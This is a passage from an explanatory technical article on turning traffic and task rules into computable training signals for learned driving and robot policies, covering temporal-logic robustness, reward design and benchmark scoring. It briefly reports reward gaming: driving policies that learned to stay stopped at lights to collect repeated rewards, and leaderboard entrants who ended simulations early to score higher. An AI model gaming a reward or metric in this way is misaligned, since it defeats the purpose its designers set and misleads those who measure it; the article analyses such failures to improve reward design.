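# Formal rules as training signals for learned driving and robot policies

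## Policies, training signals and formal rules

A formal rule is a requirement on behaviour written precisely enough for a computer to check. "Keep at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front" becomes a formal rule once its author defines "in front" and how to measure the gap. Engineers have long built such rules into the control software of vehicles and robots. They can also use a rule while a machine is still learning, by having a program check the machine's behaviour against the rule and feeding the result into its training. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from simulation, where a learner can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone.

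A learned policy is a function that maps what a vehicle or robot observes to what it does next. In recent driving research, it is usually a neural network. Its input might be camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command, and its output might be steering and acceleration values or a path for the next few seconds.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) is 80 metres behind a van travelling at 20. At the car's speed, the two-second rule requires a gap of 60 metres. If neither vehicle changes speed, the car will break the rule in two seconds and hit the van in eight.

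### Learning from a recorded driver, learning from reward

Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce recorded expert behaviour. Each training example pairs an observation (a gap of 80 metres, closing at 10 metres per second) with the human driver's response (lifting off the accelerator). A loss function measures how far the policy's output is from the human's, and training adjusts the network to minimise the average loss over all pairs. This procedure includes no explicit rules, so the policy tends to copy the recorded drivers whether they kept a two-second gap or tailgated. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a human produced training data by driving a simulated car. The driver stayed under 60 km/h and tried to avoid collisions but ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so a policy that copied this driver perfectly would ignore them too.

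In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy drives, a reward function returns a number after each step, and the algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines the return as the sum of these rewards over an episode, which is one complete drive. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

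In the van example, the penalty and the discount factor determine whether braking earns the higher return. Let the reward for each second be the distance covered divided by 30 metres, minus a penalty p if the car ends that second inside the two-second gap. Over five seconds, a car that holds its speed collects 5 points for progress and ends three of the seconds in breach, so its undiscounted return is 5 − 3p. A car that brakes evenly to 20 metres per second over the first two seconds collects about 3.67 and never breaks the rule. Braking earns more only if p is larger than about 0.44. With a smaller penalty, an algorithm that maximises the return perfectly will learn to tailgate. With a steep discount of γ = 0.5 per second, the late breaches count for less, and p has to exceed about 0.81.

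Knox and colleagues tested nine published reward functions on a simple comparison between a drive that ends in a crash halfway and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine wrongly assigned the crash the higher return.

Many current systems learn first by imitation and then go through a second training stage, often RL. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey such policies in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They argue for the second stage because small errors add up once the policy's own actions determine what it sees next, and recordings of good drivers contain few recoveries from mistakes.

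### When the rule is a program that scores

A training signal is rule-derived if its value comes from checking behaviour against a stated rule. It is procedural if a program, here called a rule evaluator, runs that check. For the two-second rule, the evaluator subtracts twice the speed from the gap. At 30 metres per second with a gap of 50 metres, the result is −10, which means the gap is 10 metres too short. The evaluator can return only whether the rule was met, or this margin as well. Researchers often write rules about order and time in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". They can then compute a comparable signed margin, called robustness, from the rule.

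The learner usually receives only the −10, not the sentence about two seconds. It doesn't know the rule's purpose or the exceptions the programmer forgot, and any habit that earns the same score is as good as the intended one. For example, *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) describes an earlier reward function for simulated driving that rewarded the car for having speed zero at a red light. Some policies then learned to stay stopped when the light turned green, because the next red would come soon and earn them another reward.

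The evaluator may also have better information than the policy. In a simulator, it can use the exact gap, whereas a camera-based policy has to learn from images which situations will lower the score. A policy can fail to learn this even when the rule, the evaluator and the reward are all correct.

Rules can also be used in two ways other than as training signals. One is to program the rule into the controller. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which is common in this field, is a formula that sets a car's speed according to the distance to the nearest vehicle ahead. A car controlled by IDM keeps its distance because this code runs throughout the drive, and no learning takes place. The other is to give the rule to the policy as input, for instance as a line of text to a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which is a pretrained vision and language model adapted to output driving or robot actions.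 An operator can then change the text between drives, whereas changing a rule that acted only through a training signal requires more training.

The same scoring code can be part of a planner, a benchmark metric and a training signal. PDM-Closed, a planner with hand-written rules, generates several candidate paths while driving, scores each one and follows the best. *NAVSIM* (2024) adopted that scoring function as its benchmark metric. Yang and colleagues report that researchers now commonly use the metric directly as an RL reward.

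### Where a rule can enter training

There are seven main entry points:

- Reward or penalty: the evaluator's result changes the number the learner receives at each step, as when Jaeger and colleagues scale down the reward for progress while the car is speeding.
- Ending the episode: a serious breach stops the drive, so that the learner forfeits all the reward it could still have collected.
- Constraint: the algorithm maximises return subject to a limit on breaches, instead of trading breaches against progress at a fixed price.
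- Action filter: a component, also called a shield, replaces or removes a rule-breaking action before the vehicle executes it.
- Extra loss term: imitation learning charges the policy for predicted paths that break the rule, on top of the charge for departing from the human driver.
- Extra label: the network learns to predict the evaluator's verdict as an additional task, as the winning entry in the 2024 NAVSIM competition did for a set of candidate paths.
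- Ranking of sampled actions: the policy proposes several actions or paths, the evaluator orders them, and training moves the policy toward the better ones.

Some of these methods can make a car drive lawfully even when its policy alone would not. While an action filter is running, the car may keep its distance even if the policy would drive badly on its own. Similarly, in one variant of ranking, the evaluator picks the best proposal during the drive without changing the network. Yang and colleagues point out that such selection cannot help when all the policy's proposals are poor.

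### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

In open-loop evaluation, the policy receives recorded situations, and the tester compares its predictions with what the human did. These predictions do not affect what comes next. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives, and each action changes the situation it faces next.

The difference between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation matters a great deal for rules. Suppose a policy predicts a final position behind the van that is five metres too far forward. An open-loop metric records the same five-metre error as for a position five metres too far back, although only the first reduces the gap. The next test item starts again from the human's position, so the error cannot grow, whereas in closed loop the car makes its next decision from five metres closer to the van.

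In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) ran the same four planners in open loop and closed loop on nuPlan, a benchmark they built from recorded city driving. All scores run from 0 to 1. The open-loop score measures closeness to the human path and the closed-loop score measures driving quality, so only the planners' order within each column matters.

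| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver (imitation learning) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Raster planner (learned) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| IDM planner (programmed rule) | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Straight line at constant speed | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The planner that best imitated human paths did worse in closed-loop driving than the IDM planner, which uses a simple following rule. Part of the IDM planner's lead may be an artefact, since nuPlan's reactive traffic also follows IDM, as Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge. But the planner also led in replayed traffic, so this cannot be the whole explanation. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM traffic with learned traffic and found that the advantage of rule-based planners did not carry over, while learned planners improved. The reliability of closed-loop results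 therefore depends on the quality of the simulated drivers.

### What CARLA, nuPlan and NAVSIM measure

CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving with computer-generated streets, traffic and weather. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator and used it to compare a conventional modular system with one policy trained by imitation learning and another trained by RL. Tests in CARLA are closed-loop, and researchers mostly report a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction penalty between 0 and 1.

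The form of that penalty has turned out to matter. According to the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction used to multiply the score by a factor below 1. Consider a driver that commits one infraction in every tenth of the route, with a factor of, say, 0.7. Finishing the route earns 100 × 0.7¹⁰, less than 3 points, while stopping after three tenths earns 30 × 0.7³, about 10. Entrants worked this out. The CARLA Leaderboard reports that participants had begun to end the simulation on purpose partway along the route, and it changed the formula in March 2025. The CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new penalty as

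P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ counts the infractions of type j and cⱼ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. If our driver's ten infractions are red lights, finishing now earns 20 points and stopping early about 14. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

Bench2Drive runs on CARLA and has 220 test routes across 44 kinds of interactive scenario (*SparseDriveV2*, 2026). It reports a driving score and a success rate, which counts only the routes where the vehicle reaches its destination in time without any traffic violation (*DriveDPO*, 2025).

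nuPlan starts its simulations from real situations. Karnchanachari and colleagues collected 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and a planner takes over from the recorded driver, in standard tests for 15 seconds. At-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against the traffic and failing to make progress act as multipliers that can take the closed-loop score to zero. The rest is a weighted average, with weight 5 for time to collision (how long until impact if nobody changes course), 5 for progress, 4 for the speed limit and 2 for comfort.

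NAVSIM uses a subset of the same recordings for policies that work from cameras and other sensors. The policy sees one real moment and commits to a path for four seconds. A program then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded motion, and computes the PDM score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. On the test set, human drivers score 94.8 out of 100, and a car that keeps its speed and heading constant scores 20.6. Across 151 planners, *NAVSIM* found that this score tracked closed-loop results better than distance from the human path did. However, the score still tests only single plans. *S2Planner* (2026) states that it does not measure driving over long horizons among agents that react, and Yang and colleagues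 class it as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics.

Neither this score nor nuPlan's score checks for red lights or stop signs, which is surprising given how many papers on safe driving rely on these benchmarks. NAVSIM's second version adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, along with a second stage that tests the policy on synthetic follow-up scenes. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that this version also gives the policy full marks on any item that the human driver violated in the same scene. That is sensible where the map is wrong or the road is blocked, but it also means that a rule people habitually break counts for less in the test than in the law.

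### Two questions for the evidence

When a policy trained on the PDM score does well on that score, the result shows that the training worked as optimisation, but not how the policy behaves at a stop sign. To test whether the policy keeps a rule when it is not being scored, a more informative experiment switches off whatever enforced the rule, such as the action filter or the ranking step, lets the policy drive alone and counts breaches, preferably with a measure that was not used in training.

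A policy that keeps a rule in training may break it in situations it was not trained on, such as denser traffic, another town or a different vehicle ahead. UrbanDriver, which was trained without a rule signal, gives an idea of how hard it is to generalize to new places. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained it on Las Vegas alone, where it scored 0.57 in closed loop with reactive traffic. It scored 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. These scores do not show whether a rule signal would narrow the gaps, and strong benchmark results often do not either. Jaeger and colleagues, for example, used CARLA and nuPlan tests that allow training in the evaluation towns, and they did not test their policy in new ones.

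## Turning a written rule into a computable score

The two-second rule is easy to score because, unlike most traffic law, it already contains a number. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) point out that a monitoring program receives a vehicle's position, velocity and acceleration, whereas traffic law relies on vague concepts such as "maintaining safe distance". To connect the two, they first wrote the rule as a formula over predicates, which are basic statements that are true or false of a situation, and then gave each predicate a definition that a computer can evaluate. They did this in Isabelle, a theorem prover, so that they could verify the definitions and generate the monitoring code from them.

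Three years later, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), still found no consistent set of machine-readable traffic rules for any driving domain, and proposed a method for producing one. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has since published two sets for Germany. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) covers the Autobahn. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) covers intersections with traffic lights, with signs and with neither.

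### From statute to requirement

The first step is to decide what the law requires, and the statute alone is rarely enough to do that. Maierhofer and colleagues based the interstate rules on the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) uses two of these rules and adds a new one, R_I6.

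| Rule | Requirement in words | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| R_G1, safe distance | Keep enough distance to the vehicle ahead to avoid a collision even if it suddenly stops. After another vehicle cuts in, restore the distance within a set time. | StVO §4(1); Vienna Convention, Article 13(5) |
| R_I2, traffic to the left | Do not drive faster than vehicles in lanes to the left, unless they are in a queue, slow-moving traffic or congestion and the speed difference is slight. | StVO §7(2), §7(2a), §7a; legal commentary |
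| R_I6, no-overtaking sign | Stay in the rightmost lane where the sign applies. | StVO §2(1), §5(1), §5(3); traffic sign 276 |

R_I6 shows how much can change at this stage. The StVO prohibits overtaking where the sign stands. Huang and colleagues reason that a car in the rightmost lane complies most fully, so they turn a ban on overtaking into a requirement about lanes. That is much easier to check, but it is also stricter. A car that drives alone in the left lane past the sign overtakes nobody, and the formal rule still counts a breach. (The driver may be ignoring the separate duty to keep right, but that is another rule.)

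### Predicates and thresholds

Each term in the requirement then needs a test. For example, Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, use StVO §37 and traffic sign 294 to derive the requirement that a vehicle at an intersection with a red light must stop before the stop line. Their predicate "stop" is true when the speed is between −0.1 and 0.1 metres per second, and "in front" is true when two objects are in the same lane and at most 1.0 metre apart. The user of the evaluator sets both thresholds, and neither comes from the StVO.

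Such definitions can go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee from the English sentence. The definition of "in front" uses Euclidean distance, which ignores direction, so a car that stops 80 centimetres past the line passes this test just as well as one that stops 80 centimetres before it. The second car in the queue waits several metres from the line, so it fails if the evaluator counts it as being at the light.

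"Safe" leaves even more room than "stop". Suppose a car drives at 13 metres per second (47 km/h), 25 metres behind another car at the same speed. Its brakes take effect after one second and slow it by 8 metres per second every second, or by 4 on a wet road. Elementary mechanics then gives a different required gap for each reading of the word:

| Reading of "safe" | Required gap | Is 25 m enough? |
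|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes equally hard | 13.0 m | Yes |
| The car ahead stops dead | 23.6 m | Yes |
| Two-second rule | 26.0 m | No |
| The car ahead stops dead, wet road | 34.1 m | No |

The wording of R_G1 rules out some of these readings, but it doesn't specify the reaction time or the deceleration. Whoever writes the evaluator has to choose those values, and a policy trained with it will learn the gap they imply.

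### Writing the formula

A predicate describes one moment, while most traffic rules concern what happens over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines predicates with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒), and adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "until" and "next". An LTL formula is either true or false of a sequence of situations. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, such as "within three seconds". *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (Lin, Li and Althoff, 2022) reports that the interstate and intersection rules are in metric temporal logic.

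With these operators, Manas and Paschke write the red-light rule as

always( at intersection ∧ light is red ⇒ stop line in front ∧ stopped ).

"Always" applies to every time step, including the approach. If the evaluator counts the car as being at the light as soon as it enters the lane the light controls, a car braking normally 20 metres before the line already breaks the rule, because it is neither within a metre of the line nor stationary.

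Exceptions make the formulas longer. For example, drivers have to make way for emergency vehicles, even at a red light. Manas and Paschke add this with an "or", so the formula is satisfied if the car has stopped before the line, or if a priority vehicle is behind it and it crosses the line. For brevity, they leave out a test for the blue light or siren, so the printed formula also allows a driver to run a red light ahead of an ambulance that is not on a call. A more serious problem is that the formula only permits the driver to make way, whereas the law requires it. Manas and Paschke treat a car that stays behind the line and blocks the emergency vehicle as a violation, but that car satisfies the formula because it has stopped before the line.

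The safe-distance rule has an exception of a different kind, which depends on time. When another vehicle cuts in, the gap may become too short through no fault of the car behind. In simplified form, R_G1 is

always( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬ cut-in began within the last t_c seconds ⇒ keeps safe distance ).

The evaluator detects the start of a cut-in by checking that "cut-in" is true now and was false one step earlier. Someone must also choose the recovery time t_c. If it is zero, another vehicle's manoeuvre puts the car in breach, and if it is very long, the car can follow too closely for a long time after every cut-in.

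Authors also leave out exceptions. Huang and colleagues dropped some from R_I2 because their dataset contained no ramps or broad lane markings. The omission is harmless as long as the policy stays on roads without these features, but on a road with ramps the evaluator could penalise lawful driving. Their printed formula also lacks the condition that a car may pass a queue only at slightly higher speed, so taken literally it allows a car to pass stationary traffic on the right at any speed.

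In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) consider it cumbersome and often intractable to write out every combination of circumstances in which requirements conflict. This is one reason why some researchers instead rank rules by priority in a rulebook.

### From true or false to a margin

An LTL formula is false whether a gap is one metre too short or 20 metres too short, so a learner that receives only this result cannot detect an improvement from 20 metres to one. Signal temporal logic (STL) solves this by building predicates from measured quantities, such as "the gap minus 26 metres is at least zero". Each formula then has a numerical score, called its robustness, which is positive if the behaviour satisfies the formula and negative if not.

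Let ρ(φ, t) be the robustness of formula φ at time t. In the standard definition, which Halder and colleagues set out, it follows from these rules:

- Predicate "x is at least c": ρ = x(t) − c.
- "Not φ": ρ = −ρ(φ, t).
- "φ and ψ": ρ = the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t).
- "φ or ψ": ρ = the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t).
- "Always φ": ρ = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all times t′ in the interval.
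- "Eventually φ": ρ = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over all times t′ in the interval.

"If φ then ψ" means the same as "not φ, or ψ", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t).

Suppose the required gap is 26 metres and an evaluator measures the actual gap at four moments:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 32 m | 28 m | 25 m | 27 m |
| Margin | 6 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Rule kept? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

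"Always keep the gap" has robustness min(6, 2, −1, 1) = −1, which means the car broke the rule and was one metre short at its worst moment. "Eventually have the gap" has robustness max(6, 2, −1, 1) = 6.

Since "always" takes the minimum, only the worst moment affects the score. A car that stayed at 25 metres throughout would also score −1, despite being in breach four times as long. Our car's score would also be the same if it had kept 60 metres instead of 32 at the first moment. Researchers have proposed many alternatives. Halder and colleagues list measures that average or accumulate over time, measures of how far an event is from happening on time, and measures that combine the size and duration of a violation. They add their own, which combines spatial and temporal violations. Minimum and maximum are also awkward for gradient-based optimisation, so researchers often replace them with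 smooth approximations, which no longer give exactly the original robustness.

### Comparing metres with metres per second

A formula that joins two rules with "and" takes the smaller of their margins as its robustness, which only makes sense if the margins are comparable. Suppose a car has 2 metres more than the required gap and drives 1 metre per second below the speed limit. The joint robustness is min(2, 1) = 1, set by the speed limit. If speed is measured in km/h instead, the speed margin becomes 3.6 and the joint robustness becomes min(2, 3.6) = 2, set by the gap. Changing the unit would therefore give a learner a signal about a different rule, even though the car drives the same way.

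This can also happen within a single rule. For example, the rule might be "if the van is in my lane, then keep the safe gap", with the van overlapping the lane by 0.3 metres and the gap 10 metres too short. The robustness is the larger of −0.3 and −10, which is −0.3. If the driver brakes until the gap is only 1 metre too short, the robustness is still −0.3, because the smallest change that would satisfy the formula is for the van to move 0.3 metres to the side. Braking, which the rule is meant to encourage, doesn't raise the robustness until the gap is less than 0.3 metres too short.

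The usual remedy is to scale the margins. For example, *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each margin by a nominal scale for its predicate. This preserves the sign, so a breach never becomes compliance, but whoever picks the scales still decides how many metres of gap count the same as one metre per second of speed.

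Fixed scales can also compress the signal into a narrow range. Lin and colleagues examined an earlier set of margins for the German interstate rules. These margins used fixed constants to scale every predicate's value to between −1 and 1. The constants had to be large enough for rare extremes, such as two vehicles many lanes apart, so the values for ordinary situations ended up close to zero. Across 1,000 randomly selected data points, the values for "in the same lane" covered a range of only 0.47 out of a possible 2.

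### Model predictive robustness

Lin and colleagues also object that such a margin describes only the current positions. Two cars that each have 2 metres more than the required gap get the same margin, even if one is falling back and the other is closing in at 10 metres per second and will break the rule in a fifth of a second. Their alternative, model predictive robustness, measures how likely a predicate is to keep its current truth value over the next few moments.

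They compute it in four steps:

1. Check whether the predicate is true or false now.
2. Sample many paths that the car could physically follow from its current state. They used 1,000 paths over 1.5 seconds and let the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion.
3. At each time step, find the share of paths on which the predicate has the same truth value as now. The average of these shares over all steps is P.
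4. Rescale P with the smallest and largest values found in a dataset, and add a minus sign if the predicate is false now.

For a predicate that is currently true, this gives

ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

For the safe distance, P_min was 0.196 and P_max was 1. If P is 0.6 for the car that is closing in and 0.95 for the car that is falling back, their robustness values are 0.50 and 0.94. The two cars no longer have the same score, and all predicates are on a scale from −1 to 1 without anyone having to convert metres into seconds.

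Sampling 1,000 paths at every step is slow, and the future movements of other vehicles are unknown while driving. Lin and colleagues therefore used highD, a dataset of vehicle movements recorded on German motorways, to train a regression model that estimates the result from the current measurements alone. The model takes under 5 milliseconds per predicate on average. The values for "in the same lane" now covered a range of 1.96 instead of 0.47.

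They then added the robustness of three rules (safe distance, unnecessary braking and the speed limit) to the cost function of a conventional planner and ran it on 100 recorded scenes. With the new measure, 88% of the planned paths were more robust than the human driver's, compared with 54% with the older margins. These percentages are only partly comparable, because each planner was scored with the measure it had optimised. Scoring both planners with a third measure, or counting their rule breaches, would have been a better test.

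The method also moves some of the arbitrary choices into the evaluator, because P depends on the evaluator's time horizon and the paths it samples. P gives a violent swerve the same weight as driving straight on, provided the car can do both. Lin and colleagues say that other predicates and datasets may need a carefully redesigned prediction model.

### Where the evaluator gets its facts

In a simulator, the evaluator can read positions, speeds and the phase of every traffic light directly from the program's state. A map supplies fixed features such as lane boundaries, stop lines and speed limits. For recorded drives, the positions are estimates and the map may be out of date. Some facts are in neither source, such as whether a police officer is waving traffic through. A developer can ask a vision-language model about the camera image, but the answer may be wrong, and there is usually no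 ground truth to check it against.

Manas and Paschke evaluate their formulas on scenario files that contain vehicle movements, road markings and lights. They assume that exceptional situations are detected correctly, which they acknowledge may not always hold. Huang et al. and Lin et al. also compute their predicates from recorded vehicle states, so none of these results shows how well the rules would work with predicates extracted from a car's own cameras.

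The harm from a wrong predicate depends on where the predicate sits in the formula. If the evaluator wrongly places the van in another lane, the safe-distance rule's condition is false, so the whole rule counts as satisfied. The learner can then follow the van at three metres and still receive a positive score. If the evaluator wrongly places the van in the same lane, the learner is penalised for lawfully driving beside it.

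Brief errors matter much more in a rule that uses "always", because one false frame is enough to breach it. If a predicate is wrongly false in 1% of frames, independently of each other, a perfectly lawful 15-second drive at ten frames per second has a 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%, chance of at least one false breach. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be lower, but 99% accuracy per frame is still much less reassuring than it sounds. A rule that uses "eventually" has the opposite weakness, because one false detection is enough to satisfy it.

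Consistent errors in the score are worse for training than random ones. Much of the noise from random errors averages out over enough drives. But if the map has the wrong speed limit for a road, the score rewards the wrong speed on every drive there, and more training makes the policy better at driving at that speed.

Speed also matters because RL may need millions of evaluations. Manas and Paschke's monitor took about 2.7 seconds per rule, so a million evaluations in sequence would take about a month. Huang and colleagues considered using robustness values as input features for their network but decided against it because computing them repeatedly took too much compute. These demands push developers towards simpler predicates, which are faster to compute but usually cruder.

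### Language models as drafters

Writing these formulas by hand takes expertise in both law and logic, so researchers have tried to have language models do it. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RESTL*, trained a small language model, LLaMA 3-8B, to translate English requirements into STL. They first fine-tuned it on pairs of sentences and formulas. They then used RL with four learned scores, which covered the basic propositions, the meaning, the length and the similarity to a reference formula. They tested it on 2,000 examples from each of two datasets:

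| Model | Formula accuracy, STL-DivEn | Formula accuracy, DeepSTL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (early 2024 version) | 47% | 23% |
| LLaMA 3-8B, fine-tuned only | 50% | 29% |
| KGST, the best earlier system | 56% | 45% |
| RESTL | 68% | 60% |

Formula accuracy measures whether the output matches the reference symbol by symbol, so a correct formula written in a different form scores lower. The general-purpose models in the comparison are also old, and current ones may do considerably better.

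The kinds of errors are more informative than the totals. In 100 formulas from RESTL, Fang and colleagues counted 18 errors in numerical values, 15 in operators, 6 in the basic propositions and 14 cases of redundancy. The model that was only fine-tuned made 39 operator errors. In one example, a signal had to stay below 0.3 from one to three time units later, and the fine-tuned model wrote "eventually" instead of "always". In the gap example above, this mistake would change the score from −1 to 6 and reward the learner for a drive that broke the rule. In another example, the model left out the condition that the car is in reverse gear, so the rear brake would have to engage whenever the rear radar detected something.

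These results probably overstate how well the same models would do on legislation. One dataset is synthetic, and the other consists of GPT-4 text checked by humans. Their sentences generally contain the numbers the formula needs. A model translating StVO §4(1) would have to make up the reaction time and the deceleration, and there would be no single reference formula to compare its output with. Zeng and colleagues mention a system, TR2MTL, that applies the idea to traffic rules.

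Automatic checks can catch some of the mistakes. Zeng and colleagues have a language model draft STL specifications of dangerous traffic scenarios, such as a vehicle cutting in too closely. A type checker then examines which road user each clause may influence and what information the clause may use, and returns any errors to the model for repair. Starting from descriptions, the full system produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation. This result also depends on the program that generates the traffic, so it does not measure the accuracy of the drafting alone. This kind of checker also cannot detect a wrong threshold, such as 20 metres where it should be 26.

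People may not be very good at checking a formula by reading it, even though this is the obvious safeguard. Halder and colleagues note that user studies have cast doubt on how interpretable STL specifications are, but add that in engineering practice experts write the formulas or derive them from data. Fang and colleagues had five trained annotators compare formulas from RESTL and GPT-4 on STL-DivEn. The annotators preferred RESTL's in 61% of cases and GPT-4's in 13.5%. The comparison measured which formulas experts find clearer and more accurate, but did not test whether a traffic lawyer would notice a wrong operator.

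A lawyer may find it easier to judge examples than formulas. Manas and Paschke prepared two versions of each test situation, one in which the car handles the exception properly and one in which it does not. A lawyer can say which drive is lawful without reading logic, and a program can check whether the formula gives the same result. For instance, evaluating the emergency-vehicle formula on a car that stays behind the line reveals the formula's fault.

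## Rule scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

A rule evaluator can score a single moment or a whole drive, but an RL algorithm needs rewards that add up to a return. The designer must therefore choose when the learner receives the score and in what form. The three main designs are a fixed penalty for every step that breaks a rule, a single reward at the end equal to the robustness of the whole trajectory, and rewards from a small automaton that tracks progress through a rule or task.

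The gap example shows how the designs differ. In the first drive, which we call roomy, the car's margins over the required gap were 6, 2, −1 and 1 metres. In a second, tight drive, they were 1, 1, −1 and 1 metres.

### A fixed penalty for each step in breach

In the simplest design, the evaluator checks the rule at each step, and the learner receives −1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. The roomy and tight drives each have one step in breach, so both receive −1, regardless of the size of the breach. The reward also stays at 0 as the margin shrinks, so the learner can find the limit only by crossing it.

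Step penalties do have two practical advantages. Any standard RL algorithm can use them because they add up over time, and a longer breach brings a larger total penalty, which gives the car an incentive to restore a lost gap. But the total depends on the simulator's step length. At one point per step, the penalty for a one-second breach is 10 points at 10 steps per second and 25 points at 25 steps per second. A developer who changes the step length without rescaling the penalty therefore changes the weight of a breach relative to one-off rewards, such as the reward for arriving.

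Li, Patel and Büskens (2024), in *Let Hybrid A\* Path Planner Obey Traffic Rules*, used this design to train a policy that chooses between staying in lane, moving left and moving right. A conventional planner then works out the path. The policy received −1 for each step outside the rightmost lane when traffic was not dense, and −1 for each step in which the car crossed a lane boundary without a safe distance to the vehicle ahead. They trained it on a simulated oval with one other vehicle, which drove at 1 km/h, while the policy's car could reach 2 km/h. They tested it on a map with a crossroads.

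How often the policy made decisions made a large difference. Policies that acted at every simulation step issued so many lane-change commands that the planner rejected them at first, and compliance with the right-lane rule fell as low as 78% of steps. When the policy decided once every 300 steps and learned from the reward accumulated in between, compliance stayed above 85% across three training runs. Li, Patel and Büskens also ran the system on two model cars to show that it works in real time, but give no compliance figures for those cars.

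All the variants used the same rule reward, so the experiment cannot show how a policy would have driven without it. The reward also has no term for progress, so a car that stays behind the slower vehicle in the right lane forever breaks neither rule and gets the maximum reward of zero. In one test of another variant, the car did little except follow.

### Robustness of the whole trajectory

With a robustness reward, the evaluator receives the complete trajectory and returns one number at the end. The score now reflects the size of the worst breach, so a gap that is 20 metres too short scores −20. The roomy and tight drives still both score −1 because their worst moments are the same. Scoring only the worst moment also removes the incentive to recover. Once a car has been 10 metres too close, its score cannot rise above −10, even if it drops back instead of staying 9 metres too close.

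In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016), Li, Vasile and Belta used temporal logic in reinforcement learning with continuous states and actions, which to their knowledge no one had done before. They trained a Baxter robot to put a piece of bread in a toaster. The formula required the robot never to hit the table or the toaster, to eventually reach the slot, and to keep its gripper closed until then and open afterwards.

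In each round of training, the robot made 10 attempts of about six seconds. The algorithm gave each attempt a weight proportional to e^(R/η), where R is its robustness and η is a parameter that limits how far the policy can change in one round. It then moved the policy towards the attempts with high weights. After 80 rounds, the robot succeeded in all 10 trials. With a hand-made reward that combined the distance to the slot, the distance from the toaster and the gripper position, the robot failed to learn the task because it never learned when to open the gripper. Li, Vasile and Belta had tuned that reward's three weights by hand, since an exhaustive search on a physical robot was infeasible.

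They attribute much of the difference to the minimum in the robustness formula. Only the requirement with the worst margin determines the score at any time, so the learner works on that one until another has the worst margin. The minimum also makes the method sensitive to units. The gripper position ranged from 0 to 100, so they first had to rescale its margin to match the others.

The advantage was smaller on simpler problems. When a simulated arm had to reach one goal while avoiding two obstacles, a well-tuned reward based on distances did about as well as robustness. Robustness did considerably better when the arm had to visit three goals in a fixed order. These comparisons measured performance by robustness, which favours policies trained on it, although a positive value does guarantee that the arm completed the task.

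The printed score for the toast task appears to contain an error. By definition, the score for "hit neither the table nor the toaster" should be the smaller of the two margins, but the equation takes the larger. A hand inside the toaster would therefore pass as long as it was clear of the table. This mistake is easy to make and to overlook, though the robot's success suggests that it may be only in the printed equation.

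### Smoothed robustness and average margins

A smoothed minimum lets the other moments count a little. For margins m₁, m₂, … and a sharpness β, a common version is

ρ_β = −(1/β) · ln( e^(−βm₁) + e^(−βm₂) + … ).

The table adds a lawful drive, in which the car always has exactly one metre to spare.

| Signal | Roomy: 6, 2, −1, 1 | Tight: 1, 1, −1, 1 | Lawful: 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step penalty | −1 | −1 | 0 |
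| Robustness | −1 | −1 | 1 |
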